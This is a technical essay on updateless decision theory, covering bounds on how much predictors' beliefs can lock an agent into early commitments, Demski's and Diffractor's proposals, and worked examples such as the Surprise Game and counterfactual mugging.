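AIXI could discover its mistake by deviating once, and Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration as a remedy. An updateless agent in the trap with seven histories can't discover its mistake this way, because deviating doesn't replay the first observation.

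Evidence that contradicts the trap doesn't help either. Suppose the agent has always been obedient and the first observation is bad. This would be impossible if the trap were real, so an agent that updates would stop believing in it. But the predictor in the trap also checks what the agent would do after a bad first observation. Under the prior, deviating there would still prevent the good start. So the updateless agent keeps obeying even after an observation that shows the trap isn't real.

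The belief can be weak. If the prior gives the trap a probability of 1 percent, an otherwise obedient agent believes that deviating at any history lowers the chance of a good start by one percentage point. In the earlier arithmetic about lock-in, an effect of that size was enough to stop the agent from deviating.

There are two ways to use the bound against such a prior. The stricter one requires every environment in the prior to be strong and locally affine, which excludes the trap. The other applies the requirement only to the agent's overall beliefs about the first observation, and includes the trap in its linearised form. If the trap covers N histories and has prior probability w, it contributes w · N to the total, so w can be at most 1/N. On the tree with seven histories, a probability of 1 percent would be low enough. With twenty observations, there are more than a million histories,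 so w would have to be below one in a million.

### Limited demands and the no-traps assumption

Diffractor justifies the bound by the principle that a belief no evidence could refute should have only a limited effect on what the agent does. The driver in the desert can fully determine one decision, and a predictor who checks a random history can have a small effect on each of many decisions. Neither can determine everything the agent does for the sake of a single past event.

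Diffractor presents this as the updateless counterpart of an assumption in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. The usual measure of success there is *regret*, the expected utility of the best policy for an environment minus that of the learner. The learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps it has, so that its average regret per step goes to zero. A *trap* is a state that makes success impossible once the learner enters it.

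Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example with two environments. In the first, action *a* earns a reward of 1 each time, but taking action *b* even once makes the reward 0 forever. In the second, *a* and *b* are swapped. A learner whose first action is *a* with probability p loses all reward with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. Its expected loss is then at least half the available reward in at least one of them, and no learner can improve on that without prior knowledge.

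Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming either that the environment has no traps or that the learner starts afresh after each episode. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) observe in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* that most algorithms with regret guarantees depend on every error being recoverable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that trial and error works only if catastrophe is impossible, so a surgical robot, for example, should not try every possible behaviour.

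The bound on influence has the same role but excludes something different. Kosoy's first environment fits on the tree of histories if a 1 stands for a reward and action 1 is the fatal one. The chance that a 1 comes next is 1 − π(h) after a history h containing only 1s, and 0 after any history that contains a 0. Each event depends on at most one decision, and the influence is at most 1, so this environment is strong and locally affine even though one wrong action is fatal.

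The bound rules out the obedience trap, in which very many decisions can ruin the same event. It does not rule out ordinary traps, in which one decision can ruin many later events, so an updateless agent that has to learn which actions are safe will still need an ordinary no-traps assumption, or help.

Asking for help can work in the ordinary case. In Kosoy's algorithm, the learner hands a decision to an advisor whenever it isn't confident that its preferred action is safe. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action. For a finite set of possible environments, regret grows at most in proportion to the 3/4 power of the planning horizon, and the number of requests for help grows at most in proportion to the 1/4 power. Making the horizon 10,000 times as long therefore raises the limit on regret about 1,000 times and the limit on requests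 about 10 times. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in their setting, any algorithm that avoids catastrophe by asking for help also earns high reward. It is less clear who could advise an agent about the effect of its policy on an event that is already over.

The bound is a theorem about strong locally affine environments. Applying it to an agent requires assuming that the agent's world is such an environment, or close enough to one. The proof doesn't show that real predictors respond to each decision separately, and a predictor that demands obedience in every decision is logically possible. A designer who leaves such predictors out of the prior is assuming that they are rare or unimportant.

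### Keeping a secret in a hundred situations

Some ordinary people violate the bound too. Suppose a woman will share a secret only with a friend who would keep it in all of 100 situations, such as after a quarrel or when a journalist offers money. Her caution is reasonable, since one leak would do the harm. But her rule has the same form as the obedience trap, with 100 decisions instead of seven. For a friend who would always keep the secret, each decision has an influence of 1 on whether she confides in him, so the total is 100.

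An affine environment could only represent a more lenient person, for example one who thinks of a single situation at random and judges the friend by that. The chances that she confides in him are then:

| The friend's policy | She requires all 100 | She judges by one at random |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the secret in every situation | 1 | 1 |
| Tells it in exactly one | 0 | 0.99 |
| Keeps it with probability 0.99 in each | 0.37 | 0.99 |
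| Tells it in half of them | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that mistook the first kind of person for the second would lose heavily. Suppose that, judged in advance, her confidence is worth 10 units to the agent and telling the secret in one particular situation is worth 1 unit. The agent would expect to lose only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 units by telling, so it would decide to tell. But it would actually lose all 10 units, because she would never confide in it.

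A more realistic rule, under which she examines only a few of the 100 hypothetical situations, lowers the total but can still leave it above one. If she picks five at random and requires discretion in all five, each situation has an influence of 0.05 for a reliable friend, since that is the chance that she considers it. The total is then 5. Under this kind of rule, the total for a reliable friend always equals the number of situations examined.

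It may be more realistic to say that she judges the friend's character and that the 100 situations involve one decision, whether to be discreet. If the friend makes this decision once for all 100 situations, it has an influence of 1 and the bound holds. In *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, Diffractor likewise suggests that an agent could value a policy of not revealing secrets because it helps on average, without working out which situations benefit from it. But grouping situations this way requires a rule for which ones belong together, and Diffractor knows of no principled one.

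The most convincing reply is that preventing lock-in doesn't require a limit of exactly 1. A total of 100, spread over a million histories, still leaves an average influence of only 0.0001, so the cautious woman could never control most of what the agent does. Diffractor regards the limit of 1 as much stronger than necessary, and would accept even an infinite total if decisions made for the sake of earlier events became rare enough over time. But such a looser limit doesn't follow from the rule that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so it would have to be a further assumption about which predictors the agent will meet.

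## When early commitments stop controlling later decisions

At a history with a prior probability of one in a million, an influence of only 0.0001 on the first observation can outweigh everything else the decision affects. So to find out how often an agent will defer, we have to compare its influence on other events with the prior probability of its own history.

### Comparing influence with probability

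The *baseline distribution* μ gives the agent's prior probability of reaching each history under the policy it expects to follow. Every run begins at the empty history, so μ(∅) = 1. If each observation is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a history h of length d has μ(h) = 2⁻ᵈ.

Suppose the agent switches its action at h. The switch changes the chance of what comes after b by m_b(h), and the agent reaches b with probability μ(b). Because utility runs from 0 to 1, getting one observation after b rather than another can't change expected utility from then on by more than 1. Diffractor concludes that the decision at h affects overall expected utility through b by at most about

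μ(b) · m_b(h).

If the agent has a 1 percent chance of reaching b and an influence of 0.5 on what follows, the decision's influence through b is at most 0.005. This limit is exact for small changes in π(h) but approximate for a complete switch, which may change several events on the same path at once.

For the first observation, b is ∅ and μ(∅) is 1, so the limit is m_∅(h). The ordinary consequences of the decision are worth at most μ(h), because what happens after h matters only if the agent gets there. Diffractor's rule of thumb is that the present situation tends to control the decision if μ(h) is larger than m_∅(h), and the agent tends to defer to its self at the start of time if m_∅(h) is larger.

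Both numbers are upper limits, so the rule can fail when the stakes are unequal. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the traveller's choice about paying has an influence of 1 on whether the driver stops. If she expects to pay, her probability of reaching town is also 1, so the rule gives a tie. Comparing the stakes breaks the tie in favour of paying, because the rescue is worth 0.99 and keeping the money is worth 0.01.

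### At most one expected deferral to the first self

Diffractor says that in a strong locally affine environment, the agent can expect to defer to its past self at most about once. Diffractor leaves out the derivation, which is short.

The expected number of times an agent visits some set of histories is the sum of their probabilities. If each observation is a fair coin toss, for instance, it can expect to visit the histories 1, 11 and 111 a total of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8 times. Now take all the histories at which the agent defers to its first self. At each of them μ(h) is smaller than m_∅(h), so

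expected deferrals = Σ μ(h) ≤ Σ m_∅(h) ≤ 1.

The last step uses the bound on total influence.

The ratio m_b(h)/μ(h) gives a more informative version, because it also measures how far the influence exceeds the probability. Let H be an infinite history that μ generates, and let H_i be its first i observations. A history h appears in H with probability μ(h), and this cancels the μ(h) in the ratio:

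E[ Σ m_b(H_i)/μ(H_i) ] = Σ μ(h) · m_b(h)/μ(h) = Σ m_b(h) ≤ 1.

The sum on the left runs over all lengths i, and the others run over all histories. Histories with probability zero drop out, which can only lower the total. With b = ∅, each deferral to the first self adds more than 1 to the sum on the left, so the expected number of deferrals again can't exceed 1.

The agent therefore has at most a 10 percent chance of deferring to its first self ten or more times, since otherwise the expected number of deferrals would be above 1. It also follows that, with μ-probability 1, the agent defers to its first self only finitely many times, so the share of its decisions that this self controls falls to zero.

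Without the bound, the agent can end up deferring permanently. In the earlier lock-in example, where every decision has an influence of 0.01 on the first observation, the agent defers from its eighth decision on, because the probability of its present history is then only 1/128, which is less than 0.01.

### The long-run frequency of deferral

Diffractor's own condition for outgrowing early mistakes is about this share of decisions. For every infinite history h and every finite history b, it requires

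limsup (1/n) · Σ [ m_b(h₁:ᵢ) / μ(h₁:ᵢ) ] = 0,

where h₁:ᵢ is the first i observations of h, the sum runs from i = 0 to n, and n goes to infinity. The limsup is the highest level to which the average keeps returning, however late. Each deferral to the self at b adds more than 1 to the sum, so the frequency of these deferrals can't stay above zero if the average goes to zero.

The condition has to use the ratio of influence to probability, because their product would go to zero even for an agent in permanent lock-in. In the linearised obedience trap, every decision has an influence of 1 on the first observation. If the observations are fair coin tosses, the product after i observations is 2⁻ⁱ, so its average goes to zero even though the agent never stops deferring. The ratio is 2ⁱ, and its average grows without limit.

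An agent can defer rarely and still violate the condition. Suppose it defers only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the ratio equals the step number at those steps and zero at all others. After 1,000 steps it has deferred three times, but the average ratio is 1,110/1,000 = 1.11. The average returns to about 1.11 at every later deferral.

Diffractor also mentions weaker versions, such as requiring the condition only with probability 1 or limiting the expected size of the sum. Strong locally affine environments meet both if μ is the probability distribution used, but they don't guarantee the condition for every infinite history.

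Two examples support Diffractor's view that a total of 1 is a stricter limit than necessary. In the first, m_∅(h) is half of μ(h) at every history. The influences at each length add up to 1/2, so the total over 1,000 lengths is 500, yet the agent never defers. In the second, m_∅(h) is twice μ(h) at lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and zero at all other lengths. The total is infinite, but the agent defers to its first self only ten times in its first 1,000 decisions and twenty times in its first million. The agent isn't locked in in either environment, even though neither environment can be strong and locally affine.

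### Histories the prior thought unlikely

Diffractor points out that the frequency of deferral might stay high forever on very improbable histories. Diffractor gives no example, but it is easy to construct one from the definitions.

Let μ treat each observation as a fair coin toss, and consider the single path on which every observation is 1. From the second observation on, give each history on this path an influence of twice its probability: 1/2 after two observations, 1/4 after three, 1/8 after four. These add up to exactly 1, and all other histories get zero. An environment with these influences is one in which the chance of a good first observation is

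1 − Σ m_∅(h) · π(h).

This lies between 0 and 1 for every policy and equals 1/2 for an agent that expects to toss a coin at every history, as μ requires. The environment is therefore strong and locally affine, and an agent on the path defers at every decision from the third on.

The expected number of deferrals is only 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, because the agent will probably leave the path early. According to μ, its chance of still being on the path after 20 observations is about one in a million. But μ is the agent's prior and may be wrong. If a 1 means the sun has risen, the agent will see a 1 every day and never leave the path.

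Locking in a path takes even less influence if the deferrals begin later. An influence of twice μ from the 21st observation on uses about two millionths of the budget, so a total of 1 would cover more than half a million such paths.

The agent has more protection if its prior takes the truth seriously. Let P be the process that really generates the observations, and suppose μ(h) is at least w · P(h) at every history. A prior has this property if it is a mixture of hypotheses and gives the true one a weight of w. Adding up the true probabilities of the deferring histories gives

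Σ P(h) ≤ (1/w) · Σ μ(h) ≤ 1/w,

so the true expected number of deferrals to the first self is at most 1/w. This is 100 if the truth has a prior weight of 1 percent, and a million if its weight is one in a million. Either way the number is finite, and the frequency goes to zero with true probability 1. In the sunrise example, giving 1 percent to "every observation is 1" keeps μ at or above 0.01 along the whole path. No more than 100 histories can then have an influence larger than that.

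The agent's beliefs about itself also matter, because the baseline distribution depends on the policy the agent expects to follow, while the true process depends on what it actually does. If the agent is certain that it will never play 1, it gives zero probability to every history that it can reach only by playing 1. If it reaches one of those histories anyway, no positive w exists.

### When little is at stake in the present

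So far, each decision could make a difference of up to 1 in its own situation. Suppose instead that each later decision can make a difference of only 0.01 there, while the first observation can still make a difference of up to 1. The agent now defers whenever m_∅(h) exceeds 0.01 · μ(h), and the same sum limits the expected number of deferrals to 100 instead of 1. In general, if the first observation can make a difference of up to S and each later decision can make a difference of up to δ in its own situation, the limit is S/δ.

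This can make the limit useless for long lives. Suppose half of all utility depends on the first observation and the other half is spread evenly over 1,000 later decisions, so S is 0.5 and δ is 0.0005. The limit is then 1,000 deferrals in 1,000 decisions.

A predictor can bring this about without exceeding the influence budget. It picks one of the 1,000 decision times at random, draws a history of that length from μ, and simulates the agent there. If the agent obeys, the first observation is good. Each history h has an influence of μ(h)/1,000, and these influences sum to exactly 1. By disobeying at h, the agent loses 0.5 · μ(h)/1,000 through the first observation and gains at most the same amount, 0.0005 · μ(h), in the present. If each later decision is worth even slightly less than 0.0005, the agent obeys at every history, including the likely ones.

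The bound does limit how much present utility an agent gives up in total by deferring. An agent defers at h only if the present utility it gives up there, weighted by μ(h), is at most m_∅(h) · S. Summing over all histories shows that the agent gives up at most S in expectation over its whole life for the sake of the first observation.

Whether that is reassuring depends on S. If the agent can earn a reward of up to 1 at each step and the first observation is worth only one such reward, the total loss is at most 1, and the average loss per step goes to zero as the agent's life gets longer. If the first observation determines all later rewards, S grows with the length of the agent's life, and the agent may lose all the reward available. Such an event is an ordinary trap, and the bound on influence does not remove it.

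### Deferring to one past self after another

An agent also has an influence on events after the first, and a full comparison has to include all of them. Suppose we say that the agent defers to its first k selves when

Σ μ(b) · m_b(h) > μ(h),

with the sum running over all histories b shorter than k. Each event has its own influence budget of 1, and the probabilities of all histories of the same length add up to 1. The expected number of these deferrals is therefore at most k.

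For any fixed k, the agent defers to its first k selves less and less often, whether k is ten or a million. But each observation creates another self that can cause a limited number of deferrals. After a million observations, the million earlier selves together may be able to cause a million deferrals. The bound therefore allows an agent to make every decision for the sake of some earlier self, as long as it doesn't keep deferring to the same one indefinitely.

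Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) describes a thought experiment in which Omega, the predictor from counterfactual mugging, asks for 100 dollars every week because of the same coin, which landed tails long ago. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent 10,000 dollars in every week for which its simulation of the agent on tails paid the 100 dollars. Demski observes that an updateless agent pays every week forever, because its prior probability of heads is still one half and the weekly bargain is therefore still good.

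Every event in this example stays within its budget. The decision in week 12 has an influence of 1 on whether the money arrives in week 12 of the heads branch, and no influence on the payment in any other week. The agent's situation also doesn't become less probable over time, because Omega's visits are certain if the coin lands tails, and the history keeps its prior probability of one half. So one belief from before the toss can control a decision every week, forever.

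Readers disagree about whether this is a mistake. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin. One commenter thinks paying forever is fine. If the coin was fair and Omega is honest, the policy does have the highest expected profit under the prior. It is much less attractive if the agent is wrong about what would have happened on heads, because the agent can't discover that error however many weeks it spends on tails.

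### Letting old beliefs expire

Demski takes this as a reason to make an updateless agent learn eventually. In a second example, the agent's prior assigns a 50 percent chance to ending up in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. An updateless agent on Earth may then refuse counterfactual muggings because of what the lizards would have paid. The usual claim that updateless agents accept these muggings assumes that nothing else in the prior interferes. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, and such a prior will contain many strange worlds.

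Bounded influence helps against some lizards. If they give a single reward after checking one randomly chosen decision, the influence of most decisions on Earth must be small. But if they give a separate reward for each decision, each reward has its own budget, as in the weekly mugging.

A commenter objected that updating agents have the same problem, since they might believe all their lives that a god will reward them after death for not eating apples. Demski replied that an updating agent has more ways to lose such a belief. Evidence can make the belief less probable, and direct feedback can correct the agent's value estimates. Neither changes the prior probability of Lizard World, which is all that an updateless agent considers.

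Under Demski's proposed condition, Eventual Learning, the agent at time t follows the policy that is best according to its beliefs at an earlier time f(t). Because f(t) increases without limit, the agent eventually stops using any given set of old beliefs. If f(t) is half of t, for example, then in week 100 the agent uses its beliefs from week 50. If the coin landed tails in week 1, those beliefs include the result, and the agent refuses to pay. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the beliefs from week 50 don't include this week's result, so the agent pays and can still profit from new bargains.

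A related condition, Learning-UDT, requires that for every n there is a time after which all decisions are best according to the agent's beliefs after n observations. Demski asks under what conditions ordinary updateless reasoning satisfies it, and credits Diffractor with some progress. Bounded influence gives a weaker result. For any fixed set of early events, deferrals become rare only on histories that are typical under the prior, and even there they do not necessarily stop by a known time.

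Each way of securing such a condition faces an objection. An agent that eventually updates is not consistent over time, and at the outset it may want to turn itself into one that never updates. A designer who keeps the agent updateless and limits the influences in its prior has to explain why the limit would hold in the real world. Demski suggests that the limit might arise automatically, because an agent with finite computing power can believe in only finitely many specific correlations at a time. But finite computing power doesn't seem to be enough, since a single general belief, such as "all my decisions affect the first observation", covers infinitely many histories.

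On consistency, Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no proof that updateless agents would keep their own decision procedure if they could rewrite it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory, so his reply no longer applies where the conditions of those results hold. He also replied that an agent with a broad prior might notice that never updating keeps it from learning, and change its procedure for that reason. That reply still stands.

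### Priors that leave something out

The limit of 1/w holds only if the prior gives the truth positive weight. A young or limited agent may never have thought of the true hypothesis, in which case w is zero and there is no limit. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) addresses this problem by letting the agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility. The agent asks what prior it should have had, given what it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that this revised prior recommends, without updating on the evidence in the usual sense.

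One example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice plays against a predictor who moves first and foresees her policy. She gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after the predictor has dared, and −10 if they crash. If the predictor is rational, her best policy is to dare whatever the predictor does, because the predictor will foresee this and swerve.

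Suppose Alice adopts this policy, and the predictor dares anyway. It then occurs to her for the first time that some predictors are crazy and dare whatever she does. If she decides that she should have given this possibility a prior probability of one half, then sticking to her policy has an expected utility of −5 and swerving has an expected utility of −1, so she swerves. She swerves whenever the revised prior probability is above 10 percent.

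This flexibility makes Alice exploitable. A rational predictor who knows how she deals with new possibilities can dare in order to make her think of crazy predictors, which leaves her with −1 instead of 0. She could protect herself by ignoring new possibilities whenever considering them would make her exploitable, but then she would crash into every crazy predictor. Macé and colleagues show that no version can both always avoid exploitation and always follow the best policy by its revised prior. They prefer the version that follows the best policy and is sometimes exploited.

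A revised prior can still contain a false belief about the past that the agent has always held. Open-mindedness therefore fills gaps in the prior, and some other limit has to restrain the beliefs already in it. Demski uses the term more broadly. The reference entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he last edited in May 2026, covers any approach that lets some probabilities change without fully updating on evidence.

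### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) gives each hypothesis in the prior a guaranteed minimum. In his example, the designers of an AI system know only that humans value either rainbows or puppies, with even odds. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The system can soon find out which world it is in.

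The best policy depends on whether people also care about the world that didn't come about. Demski calls hypotheses on which they do "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to Diffractor. The expected utilities under the even prior are:

| Policy | People care only about the actual world | People care equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
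| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people turn out not to value | 0 | 95 |

In the right-hand column, an updateless system makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. This lock-in comes from the prior and the utilities, with no predictor involved.

In Geometric UDT, the hypotheses bargain over the policy. If they can't agree, the system does what an updating agent would do, which gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. The system looks for the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over this fallback. It rejects always making rainbows, because that would reduce the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 0. Here more rainbows always mean fewer puppies, so no policy benefits both hypotheses and the system uses the fallback.

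Unlike a bound on influence, this guarantee doesn't require an affine environment, but it depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. In an earlier sketch, Demski let the two branches of a counterfactual mugging bargain directly. Each branch starts with 500 dollars, and Omega makes five offers. Each accepted offer gives the heads branch 10,000 dollars and takes 100 from the tails branch. The aim is to maximise the product of the two final amounts. Accepting two offers is best, since 20,500 × 300 is slightly more than the 30,500 × 200 from accepting three. Accepting all five leaves the tails branch with nothing.

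That sketch measured gains from zero. If we instead measure them from what an updating agent would have, the tails branch starts with a guaranteed 500 dollars, and any payment is a loss. So two hypotheses that each contain one result of the toss would never agree to pay Omega. The agent can still pay if a single hypothesis covers both results, so where we draw the boundaries between hypotheses determines where the agent remains updateless.

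Demski also identifies a case in which the method fails. If the prior contains two hypotheses with exactly opposite utilities, any gain for one is a loss for the other. The product of the gains is then zero even for a policy that leaves these two unaffected and produces gains for every other hypothesis. A very broad prior would contain an opposite for every hypothesis, so no policy could improve on the fallback.

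One commenter also rejected the motivation, arguing that if even odds really describe what people want, and people care equally about both worlds, then always making rainbows is correct. Demski answered that the odds represent uncertainty about the values people actually have, and that those values, whichever they are, do better under the bargain. They disagree about whether the prior is the final standard or an estimate of something else, and a bound on influence doesn't resolve that.

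### Whether any general rule exists

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto doubts that there is any general way to combine learning with the benefits of commitment. Soto's reason is that an agent has to decide in advance which of its future actions may depend on which information. Letting an action depend on information allows the agent to respond to what it learns, but it also allows others to exploit that response, as the rational predictor exploits Alice. No rule can determine, independently of the agent's beliefs, when this is worth the risk, and an agent with a bad prior may choose badly and never recover.

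Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long worked on such decision theories, replied that an updateless agent never has a reason to avoid learning, because it can take in all information and react to it as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepted this but thought the problem remained, since the earlier self still decides which reactions are good. The weekly mugging supports Soto's view, because the agent pays even though it knows how the coin landed.

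Another commenter suggested that an agent update on the results of its own computations but not on observations. Such an agent could correct its early mathematical mistakes and would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would still cooperate with the driver in the desert, but would refuse to pay in a mugging based on a digit of π once it had computed the digit. Soto questioned whether the line between computation and observation is sharp, and whether other agents would refrain from exploiting agents that follow the rule. Even if the line is sharp, the rule doesn't help with Lizard World, where the agent's error is about the world rather than mathematics.

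Some people would keep the old commitments whatever the consequences. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes following one's earlier plan as a kind of loyalty to one's past self, and defends it in an extreme case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. A woman alone at the end of the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The right one will cover her living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. A predictor has put a bomb in the left one if and only if he predicted that she would take the right one on seeing a bomb. He errs once in a trillion trillion cases. According to the essay, if she sees a bomb, as she does here, she should still take the left box and burn to death, because committing to this in advance would almost certainly have saved her the cleaning.

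A bound on influence would not save her, because a single deferral is enough to kill her. Her decision in front of the bomb has an influence of almost exactly 1 on whether there is a bomb, which is within the bound. If she expects to take the left box, the prior probability of her situation is about 10⁻²⁴. The influence is about 10²⁴ times this probability, so she defers.

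## When the effect of a decision depends on the rest of the policy

Limiting influence was one reason to study locally affine environments. The other was the hope that an agent in one could choose each action separately, as UDT1.0 does. That would work if expected utility were affine in the policy, but a locally affine environment only requires each individual step through the tree to be affine in the policy.

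### The Surprise Game

Diffractor's example is the Surprise Game. An agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or attack a monster. If it attacks, it wins and gets 1 if the monster is unprepared, but loses and gets 0 if the monster is prepared. The monster is prepared with probability p, which is also the probability that the agent attacks.

On the tree of histories, let action 1 at ∅ be to attack, so that p = π(∅). The relevant chances are then:

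| History b | Meaning of a 1 after b | Chance of a 1 | Influence of the choice to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | The fight takes place | p | 1 |
| 1 | The agent wins it | 1 − p | 1 |

Both chances are affine in p and stay between 0 and 1, so the environment is strong and locally affine. But the agent fights and wins with probability p(1 − p), which makes its expected utility

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = −p² + 0.5p + 0.5.

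The slope of this curve is 0.5 − 2p, so attacking a little more often raises expected utility when p is below 1/4 and lowers it when p is above 1/4. The maximum, at p = 1/4, is −1/16 + 1/8 + 1/2 = 9/16. An agent that never attacks gets 0.5, and one that always attacks gets 0. UDT1.1 as McAllister formalised it compares mappings from inputs to outputs, so it would also get only 0.5 unless "attack with probability 1/4" is one of the available outputs.

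The slope has two parts. If the monster's chance of being prepared is held fixed, replacing the safe reward with an attack gains (1 − p) − 0.5, or 0.5 − p. Attacking more often also makes the monster more likely to be prepared. This matters only when the agent attacks, so it subtracts p from the slope. The agent's influence on the monster is always 1, but the loss from that influence depends on how often the agent attacks.

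### Finding the slope from inside the game

An agent can work out this slope while deciding, using a method from Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016). Taylor's setting covers predictors that run a copy of the agent, and it lets the agent's action depend only on what the agent currently observes.

Suppose the monster runs one copy of the agent and prepares if the copy attacks. The agent can't tell whether it is the copy or the original, so it weights each possibility by the number of times it expects to be in that position, a rule called the self-indication assumption (SIA). In each position it counts only the causal consequences of acting there, as causal decision theory (CDT) recommends. Each position occurs once, so the agent can add the two rows below, where p is the probability that the other instance attacks.

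| The agent is | Expected utility if it attacks | Expected utility if it plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| The monster's copy | 0.5(1 − p) | 0.5 + 0.5p |
| The original | 1 − p | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.5 − 1.5p | 1 + 0.5p |

The difference between the sums is 0.5 − 2p, exactly the slope of the expected utility.

Taylor defines a policy as *locally optimal* if every action it sometimes takes is best by this kind of calculation, and proves that the best policy overall is always locally optimal. In the Surprise Game, only p = 1/4 is locally optimal. A commenter traces the result to Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), which introduced the absent-minded driver problem, discussed below.

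A locally optimal policy can be far from the best one, for the same reason that a team can be in a poor Nash equilibrium, where no member can improve the result by changing only their own action.

### Playing the recommended action outright

Diffractor responds by aiming for a good policy, not necessarily the best one. The standard method is gradient ascent. The agent starts with a guess about its own policy, estimates which action is worth playing slightly more often, shifts its guess slightly toward that action and repeats. If its guess in the Surprise Game starts at p = 0 and moves by a tenth of the slope each time, its guesses are 0, 0.05, 0.09, 0.122 and so on, and the remaining distance to 1/4 shrinks by a fifth at each step.

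Diffractor also proposes a much cruder method that needs no repeated steps or random numbers. The agent estimates the slope once, at the policy it expects to follow, and then takes the recommended action with certainty. If it expects to attack with 10 percent probability, the slope is 0.3, so it attacks. If it expects to attack with 40 percent probability, the slope is −0.3, so it takes the safe reward.

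This looks like a mistake, because attacking for certain is the worst policy available. The method depends on the agent's beliefs responding to its behaviour. If the agent kept attacking, a logical inductor couldn't go on predicting forever that it rarely attacks, because the error is easy to detect.

### What the theorem on self-referential prices proves

If a logical inductor supplies the agent's beliefs, the agent attacks on day n exactly when the price of "the agent attacks on day n" is below 25 cents, so the sentence is equivalent to a claim about its own price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if each day's sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that its price on that day is below a fixed threshold strictly between 0 and 1, then those prices converge to the threshold.

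To see why, suppose the price were 20 cents on infinitely many days. The agent would attack on each of them, so a trader could buy a share for 20 cents each time and collect a dollar. If the price were 30 cents on infinitely many days, the agent would play safe on each of them, and a trader could sell a share each time and keep the 30 cents. Either trader would exploit the market, so the price can't keep returning to 20 or 30 cents, or to any other price a fixed distance from 25 cents.

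These strategies stop working when the price is very close to 25 cents, because traders' orders must vary continuously with the price, but the agent can switch abruptly at exactly 25 cents. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on price differences too small for traders to use, and looks random to them even though it is deterministic.

If the agent attacked on 40 percent of days at a price of about 25 cents, a trader who bought one share a day would make an average of 15 cents a day, so the frequency of attacks can't stay away from 1/4. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that it keeps coming back arbitrarily close to 1/4, not that it converges.

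They illustrate the gap with sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each group is tied to its own very distant digit of π, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give every sentence a probability of 50 percent. Yet if the group of 1,000 is true, at least 90 percent of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the next 10,000 are then false, the share drops to 10 percent or less, and it can keep swinging like this forever.

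Garrabrant and colleagues do prove convergence when predictions are far enough apart that a polynomial-time computation can determine each outcome before the next prediction is due. If the agent plays the Surprise Game at times this far apart, the proportion of attacks converges to 1/4. If it plays every day, computing the earlier prices precisely enough may take too long, so only the weaker guarantee applies.

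Whether the agent earns 9/16 also depends on how the monster prepares. Suppose it prepares at random, with a probability equal to the market price. The agent then attacks on about a quarter of days and wins about three quarters of its fights, for an average of

1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 9/16.

But a monster with enough computing power could calculate the price and predict exactly when the agent will attack. If the agent kept using the same threshold, it would lose every fight and average only 3/8, less than it would get by never fighting. An agent that tossed a real coin would avoid this problem, as long as the monster can't foresee the toss.

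Diffractor expects something similar to happen in general. Traders would predict that the agent will take whichever action looks best at the current prices, and would push the prices towards values that remain accurate after the agent acts on them. The agent would end up close to a local optimum, randomising where necessary.

The theorem about prices doesn't establish that conjecture about policies. In the Surprise Game, the threshold is always 1/4 and the agent needs only one price. In a larger problem, the slope at one history depends on what the agent would do at other histories and on its estimates of its own influence. The threshold may change from day to day, and several decisions may depend on one another's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm is not a decision-making algorithm.

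### Two decisions that have to match

Even if the conjecture is true, a local optimum can be a bad place to end up. Suppose the agent plays action 1 with probability x in one situation and with probability y in another. A predictor simulates it once in each, and the two results become the first and second observations. If both are 1, the utility is 1. If both are 0, it is 0.5, and if they differ, it is 0. Expected utility is therefore

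xy + 0.5(1 − x)(1 − y).

The first observation is 1 with probability x, and the second is 1 with probability y, regardless of the first. So this environment is also strong and locally affine, and the total influence on each observation is exactly 1.

The slope with respect to x is y − 0.5(1 − y) = 1.5y − 0.5, so playing 1 more often in the first situation helps only if y is above 1/3. Likewise, playing 1 more often in the second situation helps only if x is above 1/3. An agent that expects to play 0 in both situations finds a slope of −0.5 in each, so it plays 0 in both. It gets 0.5, although playing 1 in both would give it 1.

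Changing both decisions by a small amount doesn't help either. If x and y rise together from 0, expected utility falls from 0.5 to 1/3 when both reach 1/3. It doesn't exceed 0.5 until both are above 2/3, so the agent would have to make two large changes at once to do better.

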